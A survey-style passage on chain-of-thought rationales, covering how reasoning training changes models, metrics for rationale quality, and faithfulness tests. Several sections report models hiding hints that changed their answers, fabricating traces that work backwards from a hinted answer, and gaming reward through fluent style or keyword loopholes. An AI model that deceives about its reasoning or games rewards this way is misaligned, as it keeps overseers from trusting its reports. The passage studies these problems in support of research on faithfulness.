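With larger models, researchers can ask whether training on traces builds new mechanisms or teaches the model to use existing ones. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared nine reasoning models with the base models they came from. They grouped the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result, and for each kind found a direction that steers the base model towards that behaviour. The base model then wrote the solutions itself. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's hidden state determined which direction to add.

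If steering makes the base model nearly as good as the reasoning model, the base model probably had most of the necessary skills already. The fairest comparison is between three reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-32B, which end up with similar scores. These are their results on 500 problems from MATH:

| Training | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
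| RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| SFT on another model's traces | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across all sizes and three math tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap for RL models and 11% for models trained only by SFT on traces. In a control with two of the RL models, choosing the directions at random reduced the share from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while SFT on traces teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for SFT could also mean their method failed to find the right directions.

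That conclusion seems to conflict with the evidence that fine-tuning on traces mostly brings out existing skills. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) suggests how both could be partly right. It studies backtracking, where a model abandons one approach and tries another, in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Adding a direction found in the base model's hidden states to those of the trained model made it backtrack more, but adding it to the base model's own hidden states did not. Training had apparently connected a signal already present in the base model to a new behaviour. The direction was also present in many places where the model did not backtrack, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

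Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found that SFT on traces brought many additional attention heads into use, most of which stayed active until the end of training. RL brought in fewer and kept changing them. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, switching off some of the newly active heads lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem, but raised a 7-billion-parameter model's from 40.0% to 53.3%. Park and colleagues had identified the heads by contrasting typical openings, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine". Some of the heads may therefore affect a trace's style more than its reasoning.

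*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) examined how hidden states change during a reasoning trace in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. After fine-tuning for reasoning, the hidden states moved between more distinct regimes. Transferring these patterns to base models improved their results on hard problems, which is better evidence that the patterns matter than probing could give.

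These comparisons would also need a version of each model trained on answers alone, to separate the effect of the rationales from that of further training. Yao and colleagues had such a version for their invented facts.

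## How the quality of a rationale is measured

Scoring the rationales a model writes is easier than looking inside its network. Early studies mostly counted the phrases that a model's rationale shared with a human one. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that a model can get a high score this way for explaining a label it did not choose. For example, it might label the sentences about the stick "neutral" but write the human rationale about hands. Newer measures use readers' ratings, check each step of the rationale, or test how much it helps someone else reach an answer.

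### Ratings by readers

Ratings measure whether a rationale is plausible, but readers can find a text convincing for poor reasons. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings, on a five-point scale, of rationales written by people and models. The best predictor of a rating was whether the rationale gave the answer away, though the differences were small. On CommonsenseQA, rationales that gave the answer away averaged 2.58 and the others averaged 2.44.

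Many human rationales reveal the answer. For example, a remark that Mexico produces a lot of coffee points to "Mexico" if the other options include a diner and a kitchen. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), readers who saw a rationale and the answer options, but not the question, picked the right answer 43% of the time with rationales from CoS-E and 78% with rationales from ECQA. CoS-E was written for CommonsenseQA, and ECQA is a more careful collection for the same questions.

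Such a rationale can still be informative. When readers compared ECQA rationales with sentences that merely combined the question and the answer, they preferred the rationale in 73% of cases and the combined sentence in 9%. When the rationales came from CoS-E, readers rejected both in 92% of cases.

Bhambri and colleagues tested whether the traces that train a model best are also the easiest for people to follow. They used four kinds of trace for the questions about overlapping events: long traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces, another model's explanations of them, and the short, correct traces written by a program. Each of four groups of 25 people rated five examples of one kind.

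Training on the DeepSeek traces produced the best student for every model except Qwen3-8B, but readers rated these traces the least interpretable. On five-point scales, they averaged 3.39 for interpretability and 4.59 for mental load, where a higher number means more effort and frustration. The program's traces averaged 4.77 and 2.53 but produced the worst students. They had only two steps, which makes them easy to read but leaves less for a student to learn from, so this result doesn't mean that confusing text is good for training.

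Readers are also poor judges of which steps in a trace influence later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people to identify these steps and compared their answers with the measured effects of changing the text. The readers were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

A well-formed explanation does not show that the reasoning is sound. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models questions from a graduate economics exam. Adding a misleading passage lowered the share of correct answers from 62.2% to 49.1%, but the responses kept their usual form.

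### Checking each step

Checking a rationale step by step requires deciding what counts as an error. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) separates four criteria. Validity and utility apply the ideas of a valid and a useful rationale to a single step. The other two are groundedness and coherence. In the carpet problem, a step that put Jesse's carpet at 61 square feet would be ungrounded, because the question gives 16. A step that subtracted 16 from 165 would be incoherent if nothing before it explained the 165.

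A program can check every step of an artificial maze or arithmetic problem, but a human or a language model has to judge most rationales. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), for example, has a model score each reasoning trace from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality.

The share of right answers with faulty reasoning depends heavily on the standard used to judge the reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 traces from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It counted reasoning that scored below 0.8 as flawed, which applied to 50% to 69% of each model's correct answers. The model with the highest share may simply have written longer traces, which leave more room for error.

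Many such errors do little harm. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained an error but reached the right answer. In eight, the model made the error while exploring an idea or corrected it later. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that could not change the answer. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for their answer. The people who classified the errors disagreed most about exploratory steps, so this breakdown depends partly on judgement.

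Developers also train models to score the steps of a rationale, but fluent writing can get a high score even when the reasoning is wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used such scores as the reward in RL on AIME problems. The trained models got nearly perfect scores, above 0.9, while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. Changes in style accounted for 43% of the gain in reward.

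### Helping an observer predict the model's answer

A rationale should help an observer predict what the model will answer, whether or not that answer is right. Researchers call this simulatability. The simplest way to measure it is to subtract the observer's accuracy without the rationale from their accuracy with it. But a rationale could score very well on this measure just by stating the answer, as in "so the answer is contradiction", without explaining anything.

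Hase and colleagues designed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to deal with this. They first test whether the observer can predict the model's answer from the rationale alone, without the question. If so, the rationale counts as leaking. They then calculate the observer's gain separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales and take the plain average:

LAS = ½ · (gain on leaking rationales + gain on non-leaking rationales).

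Here is an invented case with 100 rationales, 80 of which leak.

| Rationales | Correct predictions without them | Correct predictions with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 leaking | 60 | 78 | 18/80 = 22.5 points |
| 20 non-leaking | 12 | 9 | −3/20 = −15 points |
| All 100 | 72 | 87 | 15 points |

The raw gain is 15 points, but LAS is (22.5 − 15)/2 = 3.75 points. The apparent benefit came from rationales that revealed the answer, while the others lowered the observer's accuracy.

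The adjustment can change which rationales look best. One model in the study chose its answer on CommonsenseQA before writing an explanation. The observer predicted 92.3% of the model's answers when given the model's explanations, and 90.1% of the human answers when given human explanations. But the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations.

Equal weighting also makes the score sensitive to a few unusual rationales. In the invented example, each prediction about a non-leaking rationale affects LAS four times as much as one about a leaking rationale. By the study's estimate, about 97% of the human rationales in e-SNLI leak, so the remaining 3% determine half the score.

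The observer is usually another language model, which may need help where a person does not. To check this, three of the researchers played the observer for 600 examples. Their scores for individual rationales correlated only moderately (0.29) with the model's. Of the 159 rationales that helped the model, 104 made no difference to the person, often because the person could already predict the answer from the question.

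Newer versions test the observer on a different question. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the observer sees the original question, the model's answer to it and a new question about the same context, then predicts the model's answer to the new question, first without the explanation and then with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) makes a similar comparison and averages the result over several observer models. If a model explains the label for the stick by saying that a full hand is not empty, the observer might have to predict its label for someone carrying an umbrella. An explanation no longer helps by giving away the original answer, because the observer already has it.

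This version better tests whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour. But an explanation can also improve predictions by teaching the observer about the subject. If the model is usually right, an observer who learns the right rule will predict its answers better, even if the model used a different method. The benefit also depends on the task. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but there was much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

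### New information about the right answer

A sentence that only repeats the question and the answer explains nothing, even though it makes the answer easy to predict. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, measure how much a rationale adds to such a sentence. The score is

REV(x, y, r) = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b).

Here x is the question, y is the answer and r is the rationale. The empty restatement, b, combines x and y into a sentence. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, b is the statement that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. The evaluators g and g′ are language models trained to predict the answer, g from the rationale and the restatement together and g′ from the restatement alone. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator gives to y.

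If g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5 and g gives it 0.8, the score is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. A score of zero means the rationale adds no information about the answer, and a negative score means it lowers the answer's probability.

Human rationales from ECQA averaged 0.79 and those from CoS-E averaged 0.24, which fits the readers' judgments of the two collections. Rationales from e-SNLI averaged only 0.08. Chen and colleagues attribute this low average to the many e-SNLI rationales that just state that one sentence implies another. The restatement may also lower the average. In the stick example, it would be "holding a stick contradicts being empty-handed", which already contains the label, so even a good rationale could add little.

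REV can give a high score to a rationale that argues well for a wrong answer, because it doesn't measure whether the rationale is true. Chen and colleagues applied it to traces from two older models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, on CommonsenseQA. The traces supported whatever answer the model gave. LaMDA's average REV score was 0.99 and GPT-3's was 0.92, although LaMDA answered only 59% of the questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 77%.

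A leaked answer can also raise the score, despite the comparison with a restatement. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, propose a measure that tries to ignore leaks. It works in three steps:

1. Train a small, simple model to guess the answer from the rationale alone, and find the words it relies on most. These are probably leaks, since such a model can't follow much reasoning.
2. Make altered copies of the rationale in which those words suit each possible answer. The correct answer stays the same.
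3. Train an evaluator on all the copies, with a penalty if it relies on the words that change. The score is the average of log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x), which compares this evaluator with one that sees only the question.

The measures were tested on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human rationale for that question lists three facts: Chuck Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. Scores are comparable only within a column.

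| Rationale | Raw gain in accuracy | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human facts | 0.138 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Human facts plus the answer | 0.406 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Restatement of question and answer | 0.376 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.406 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Only RORA scored the human-written facts clearly higher than the restatement and the bare answer, and adding the answer to the facts barely changed the RORA score. LAS is undefined when every rationale leaks, because there is no non-leaking group to average. In a separate test, repeating the question got a REV score of 0.436, higher than any rationale in the main comparisons. An evaluator given both the question and the restatement can presumably infer the answer by comparing them.

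RORA's scores for individual rationales also correlated better with readers' judgments, at 0.36 against 0.05 for REV. But the readers were told to ignore factual mistakes, and RORA doesn't check for them either. One rationale in the paper says that the Great Wall of China is 1,948 kilometres long and concludes that it could connect baseball teams in Los Angeles and Chicago. The cities are farther apart than that, so the rationale's figure counts against its answer.

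Some leaks don't depend on particular words, which may make them harder for RORA to detect. ECQA rationales always discuss the right option first. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* describes a model that was trained on a small share of these rationales and given others at test time. It answered 93.9% of questions correctly with the sentences in their original order and 76.7% with them shuffled. The model had apparently learned to use sentence position as a clue.

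### Giving one model's explanation to another

If an explanation captures something general about a problem, it should lead other models to the same answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested this in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* with five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took a reasoning trace from one model, had another model remove any stated answer, and put the result where the other models normally write their own.

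Sharing traces raised agreement between the models from 25% to as much as 66% on 100 medical calculations based on patients' notes, and from 54% to 62% on tasks that required inferring an instruction from five examples. The best result on the medical calculations came from traces that several models wrote together, with one model selecting the most predictable continuation at each step.

The models also agreed more often on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B solved 45% of the medical problems with no trace, but only 24% when given traces from the smallest model. Removing the stated answer from a trace probably doesn't remove all leaks, since the trace may still contain every step of a calculation except the last.

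RL made traces more persuasive without always making them more accurate. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on the medical problems and gave their traces to the other five. For a DeepSeek model, agreement rose from 11% to 39%, but the other models' accuracy stayed at about 30%. For a Llama model, agreement rose from 25% to 46% and accuracy from 25% to 44%.

People also preferred explanations that produced more agreement. This finding is tentative because only 15 people took part and they compared only four ways of producing a trace. Many lacked the medical knowledge to do the calculations, so they rated the explanations' clarity without having to use them.

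### What a high score can mean

The measures track different properties, some of them only indirectly.

| Measure | Closest property | What else can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' ratings | Plausible | Giving the answer away, or being short and simple |
| Checks of each step | Valid | Fluent style, if a trained model does the checking |
| LAS and prediction of new answers | Faithful | Teaching the observer the subject |
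| REV and RORA | Useful to the evaluator | False statements that support the answer and, with REV, leaks |
| Agreement between models | Useful to other models, if the answers are also right | Errors that all the models follow |

A model that lacks the concept can still score high on any of these measures. Someone who copied a rationale without understanding it would get the same ratings, validity checks and REV score as the person who first wrote it. The prediction measures compare the explanation with the model's own answers, but a model can do well on them while using the wrong concept. Suppose a model labels a pair of sentences "contradiction" whenever it sees the word "not", and explains that this is its rule. An observer could use that explanation to predict its labels very well, even though the model doesn't know what a contradiction is.

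In Hase and colleagues' best method, the model wrote a rationale for every possible answer and then chose between them. Its rationales scored about as well as human ones on LAS, but it was not significantly more accurate than a model trained without rationales.

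## Whether a model's stated reasons are the ones it acted on

A reader can't tell from a rationale alone whether the stated reasons produced the model's answer. Researchers therefore change part of the question or the rationale and see how this affects the answer.

### Adding a hint

The hint test changes the question by adding a hint. Suppose a model labels the sentences about the stick a contradiction. Researchers then add the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is neutral" and ask again. The model now answers "neutral" and reasons in its trace that the adult could have put the stick down before walking away. The trace fails the test because it doesn't mention the hint that changed the answer. A model's score is the share of traces that mention the hint, among cases where the hint changed the answer.

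Miles Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to such tests in 2023. They arranged the options in a prompt so that the right one was always in the same place, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that place, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The traces argued for the chosen answer and never mentioned the pattern, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*.

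In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. RL that rewarded only the outcome raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When RL taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

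Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on 498 multiple-choice questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The trace mentioned the hint in 39.7% of Seed-1.6-Flash's cases, the lowest rate, and in 89.9% of DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

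These rates depend heavily on how researchers do the test, so no single number describes how faithful a model is. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Yanda Chen's study but 59% in another, which Barez and colleagues cite. In a third, which Young cites, it mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

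A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers that followed them. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. The gap could also arise because final answers are usually short and leave out most of the trace, and because a keyword search counts traces that mention the hint only to reject it.

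### Altering the trace

In the corruption test, researchers keep the question the same but cut or alter the reasoning trace, have the model answer from the changed version, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model didn't need the part they altered. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting traces short, adding mistakes and rewording them. The traces mattered much more on some tasks than on others. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the model still answered that the square root of 144 is 12 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12".

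A trace may pass either of the two tests and fail the other. A corruption test can show that the trace had no effect on the answer, while a hint test can show that it left out something that did.

The layout of a trace can also make corruption tests misleading. Solutions in GSM8K typically end with a line such as "The answer is 24." Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave such solutions to Qwen2.5-3B and altered the last third of the steps. Accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia first removed only the answer line, the same kind of change lowered accuracy by just 4 points. Without this control, it would have looked as if the important reasoning took place near the end.

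Garcia then varied the steps and the answer line separately, with 300 problems for each combination. The table shows how often the model gave the right answer.

| Steps in the solution | Right answer on the last line | Wrong answer on the last line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong | 95% | 2% |

When the last line gave the right answer, whether the steps made sense hardly affected accuracy. Garcia concludes that the answer text dominates. The results are less one-sided when the last line was wrong, because correct steps then raised accuracy from 2% to 40%, so the model did draw on them.

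Larger models were much harder to mislead. When correct steps were followed by a wrong answer line, three models with about 7 billion parameters gave the right answer at most 2% of the time. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed the wrong line in 30% of cases, and Qwen2.5-32B did so in 1%. These experiments used solutions that the models had not written themselves, and the models might respond differently to their own.

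Garcia proposes that in future corruption tests, researchers measure how often the model is right with no trace, report whether and where the traces state the answer, and alter every part of the trace in turn. The last check matters because the steps that most affect accuracy aren't always in the same place. On artificial problems whose solutions set out the quantities first and never restated the answer, damage to the early steps lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while damage to the last steps had no clear effect. Barez and colleagues also point out that an altered trace may be unlike anything the model would write. The model's answer may then change because the text is strange, even if the altered step was unimportant.

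### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision. They break this down into four criteria:

- Causal relevance: altering a step would affect the conclusion.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion really rests on the stated reasoning.
- Completeness: the explanation leaves out no critical factor.
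- Soundness: the reasoning meets the usual standards, such as those of logic.

They call all four necessary, but also write that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and describe that reasoning accurately. The second position is more sensible, because soundness is close to validity, which is separate from faithfulness.

Some traces also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. In one case that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. In the trace, a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. An analysis of the network's internal activity showed that the model had started from the 4 and worked backwards to find a value that would produce it. In another kind of case, a trace gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct length, 13, with no step that fixes the error.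 The model must have got the 13 by some route that the trace doesn't show.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests alone can't separate such cases from harmless omissions. A network computes many things in parallel, and a readable account has to leave most of them out, so a trace that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete without being false. The researchers ran hint tests on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and for every kind of hint, at least 80% of the traces failed. They gave three arguments that many of these traces were better than the tests suggested.

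They first argue that other tests give different results. When they replaced each failed trace with three dots, the answer changed for more than 20% of the traces in many settings, and for as many as 60% in one, so those traces had affected the answer. But a trace often states its conclusion, and the dots remove that too. Garcia found that models of this size depend strongly on such statements, so the test may partly detect that the stated answer is missing. A second test avoids this problem. It trains the model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time, then asks for an answer without any trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that could be tested contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

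The second argument is that models mention the hint if they get more attempts. Suppose a model changes its answer to the hinted one in n attempts and mentions the hint in c of them. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B with 16 attempts. It hardly rose when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or took the form of black squares next to an option. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness to the professor hint is really incompleteness.

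The measure is weak support for this, because it rises with k even if a model mentions the hint only occasionally. If every trace had a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time. A person who reads one trace would still find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. The nearly flat results for the other hints are also inconclusive, since a 0.5% chance per trace would give only 8% after 16 traces.

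The third argument is the best one. It asks whether the hint affects the answer through the trace or around it. Let p(question, trace) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(question with hint, original trace) − p(question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(question, trace written with the hint) − p(question, original trace).

In an invented example with the stick, the probability of "neutral" is 10% without the hint. It rises to 25% if researchers add the hint but keep the original trace, and to 60% if they remove the hint but keep the trace about putting the stick down. The direct effect is therefore 15 points and the indirect effect is 50. In the real experiments with the professor hint, all three small models showed a clear indirect effect, even though none of the traces analyzed mentioned the professor. But with the metadata hint, the larger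 Qwen3-32B's traces made the hinted answer less likely.

An indirect effect shows that the trace influenced the answer, but the trace may still leave out why the model favored that answer. The remark about putting the stick down could help to produce the answer "neutral" even if the model made the remark only because a professor had recommended that answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also had trouble detecting mentions of the hint. The language model they used as a judge found only 31% of them. They repeated two of their tests on traces without any of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

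Barez and colleagues answer this paper in a single sentence, where they accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but argue that any notable amount is still dangerous. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Barez and colleagues don't require a trace to describe every internal computation, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful. They mostly disagree about how serious it is to leave out a hint. If the hint changed the answer, a trace that omits it has left out a decisive factor and is unfaithful in the sense used here, even if everything it does mention played a part.

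How much this matters depends on what people use the trace for. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that involve written reasoning. In 217 of them, a method or a safety argument relied on the trace as an account of how the model worked. The same was true of 14 of 35 papers on medicine, where an undisclosed influence on a diagnosis could be serious. Traces are more trustworthy on tasks that a model can't do without writing out steps, so some researchers defend them as a way to monitor models for bad behaviour.

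### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Ordinary training on rationales does nothing to make them faithful, because no part of it compares a rationale with the behaviour of the model that learns to write it. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, built their training data from such comparisons. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B and followed these steps:

1. Give the model a question that contains a cue, such as "Hint: A", and record its answer.
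2. Remove the cue and record the answer again.
3. Write an explanation that states the difference. If the model chose A with the hint and B without it, the explanation is that the response would change to B.
4. Train the model to produce this explanation when asked how its answer would change without the cue.

The explanation is counterfactual, since it says what would happen if the question were different. It is also easy to check. The difficulty is that training on explanations can change how the model answers the questions themselves, and then the training labels describe a model that no longer exists. Guo and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training objective, which keeps the answers close to the original ones. Write q for the request to explain, e for the correct explanation, x for an ordinary question and y for an answer. Training reduces the average of

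−log p(e | q) + λ · KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x)),

where p₀ is the original model and p the model in training. The KL term measures how far the answer probabilities have moved, and is zero if they haven't moved at all. The number λ sets how much this counts.

The term limits the drift but doesn't stop it. Suppose the trained model now chooses B even with the hint. Its training label is still that the answer would change from A to B, but the true explanation is now that the answer would stay the same. Guo and colleagues took the new cases where the old and new explanations differed and checked which one the model gave.

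| Task | Cue | Explanation matched the model's new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | A suggested answer | 79% |
| Judging who was at fault in a Reddit story | An instruction that frames the story | 82% |
| Answering or refusing a request | A description of the user's role | 63% |

The model's explanations changed along with its behaviour, although no training label described the new behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. This result comes close to the test of whether a model's explanations change when its behaviour does, which a model that had only learned to imitate its training explanations would have failed.

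They also considered whether the cause was simply that the new behaviour was easier to explain. To check, they trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the new behaviour and its explanations. On the multiple-choice task, this copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% when the trained model explained itself. The effect also appeared in four other models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

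The researchers patched hidden states between pairs of questions that had the same hint but different answers and explanations. They patched one position and layer at a time and measured how far each patch shifted the answer and the explanation. In the trained model the two shifts had a correlation of 0.89, so the hidden states that affected the answer mostly affected the explanation too. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the behaviour-preserving term and 0.20 in the untrained model. In a parallel test on the answer to the question without the hint, the shifts were related when the researchers moved states in one direction between the two questions, but not in the other.

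### When the explanations stopped following the behaviour

The effect was not a general result of training on explanations. On the multiple-choice task, it disappeared in each of these conditions:

- The behaviour-preserving term was missing, or λ was below about 0.005. Without the term, the model's explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its current one.
- The training labels agreed with the model's current behaviour 60% of the time or less. At 70%, the effect was present.
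- The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), with a rank of 80 or less. The rank sets how complex the added change can be, and the effect appeared at a rank of 96.
- The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was the lowest of the six they tried.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the labels have to stay roughly right for the model as it changes. That fits the first two conditions but not the learning rates, because at the highest rates the model drifted far from its labels and the effect grew stronger. The threshold between 60% and 70% doesn't always hold either. When the researchers replaced all of Qwen's labels with labels from a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour best, although they became less accurate (69% instead of 88%). The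 threshold came from an experiment with random errors, which used five times the usual learning rate because random errors did little damage at the usual one. Guo and colleagues say they don't have a full account of when the effect occurs.

The model could also explain behaviour it had not been trained to explain. During the same training, the researchers taught it to answer nonsense questions, such as which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a crystal, without showing it explanations for the answers. The model correctly described how a hint affected its answers for 90.5% of these questions and for 79.8% of nonsense questions it had never seen. A model without this extra training explained the new behaviour no better than chance.

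These results cover one narrow kind of explanation. Each model learned a single task with a fixed form of question and answer, and nobody has shown that a model trained to report the effect of hints can then report the effect of a user's role. The method also needs cases where the cue changes the answer. The models almost never switched to refusing because of a user's role, so they had few examples from which to learn to predict such switches. Predicting what the answer would be without the hint shows which part of the input mattered, but not how the model got from the question to the answer.

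### Rewarding models for mentioning what mattered

Guo's models only filled in a short statement, but two other methods work on free text. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used RL to train the explanations a model writes after its answer. They inserted a random word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into questions from e-SNLI and a dataset about social situations. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or didn't mention one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise.

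Each model's score is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it. Half of the insertions had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentions them scores zero. If a model omits insertions that changed the answer as often as it mentions ones that didn't, a correlation of 0.66 means it correctly mentions or omits the insertion about 83% of the time.

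| Model | Insertion | Before RL | After RL | After RL, other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | Opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

In Cheah and colleagues' results, the improvement carries over to other question sets clearly only for opinions, and strongly only for Qwen, though they describe it as carrying over consistently. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion, opinions and random words, was weak. The paper highlights a score of 0.178 for a Llama model trained on random words and tested on opinions, but its table gives that score for a model trained on opinions and tested on random words.

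SFT, by contrast, taught Qwen to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed its answer, and Qwen's correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.55. But models trained this way still did not mention the influential words in their explanations. Detecting an influence and reporting it unprompted were separate skills, as explaining and labelling can be.

The reward also has a loophole, because a program checks only whether the inserted word or opinion appears in the explanation. In one printed example, the question is what Remy, who is in a hurry, will do after giving directions. Inserting the word "tutorially" changed the answer to the option about making sure the directions were accurate. A trained model's explanation was that Remy would go on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation received the full reward, although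 it doesn't mention that the word affected the answer and it contradicts the answer it is meant to explain.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better explanations. The researchers labelled at the start which insertions changed the model's answers and didn't update the labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that the model's answers may have drifted towards these old labels, which would raise the score even if the explanations didn't improve. Guo and colleagues measured this kind of drift and based their main result on it.

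Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained the trace itself, using models with up to 235 billion parameters. A second language model reads the trace for a question with a cue and predicts the answer to the same question without it. If the prediction is right, the trace counts as faithful. If not, the model in training rewrites its own trace to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the prediction come out right. Training then reduces

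−R · log p(good trace and answer) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(bad trace and answer)),

where R gives more or less weight to an example depending on whether its trace helped or misled the second model. Rewriting was five times as efficient as RL alone.

Their score penalises both missed influences and false reports of influence. It is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the second model detects and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies, so a second model that always suspects a cue scores zero. Training raised this score by about 35 points in tests that included six cues absent from training. But the improvement did not extend to cues against an answer. The models had apparently learned to report influence only when a cue had pushed them towards an answer.

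They also tried questions without a cue. The second model had to predict answers to related questions, for example with "most" changed to "least", and training improved its accuracy by only about 2 points. When there is a cue, adding one sentence about a professor is enough to repair the trace, but without one the trace would have to convey how the model handles the whole topic. The model's rewrites succeeded only about half the time on these questions, compared with about 90% for questions with cues. This result is more relevant to ordinary rationales, most of which are about the subject and not about a hint.

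### Describing oneself and having a concept

None of these methods teaches a model anything about the subject of the questions. Hase and Potts note that a trained model may defer to the Stanford professor as much as before. If its trace includes this deference, the trace is accurate, but the model still shows no grasp of the concept, like the one that labels pairs by the word "not".

The nonsense questions are the clearest case. The Lomar schema is made up, and there is no fact about which label it assigns, so the model had no concept to learn. It could still say correctly, about four times out of five, how a hint had affected its answer to a question it had never seen. A model can also apply a concept correctly and misreport how it did so, as when Claude added 36 and 59 correctly but described the method taught in school instead of the one it had used.

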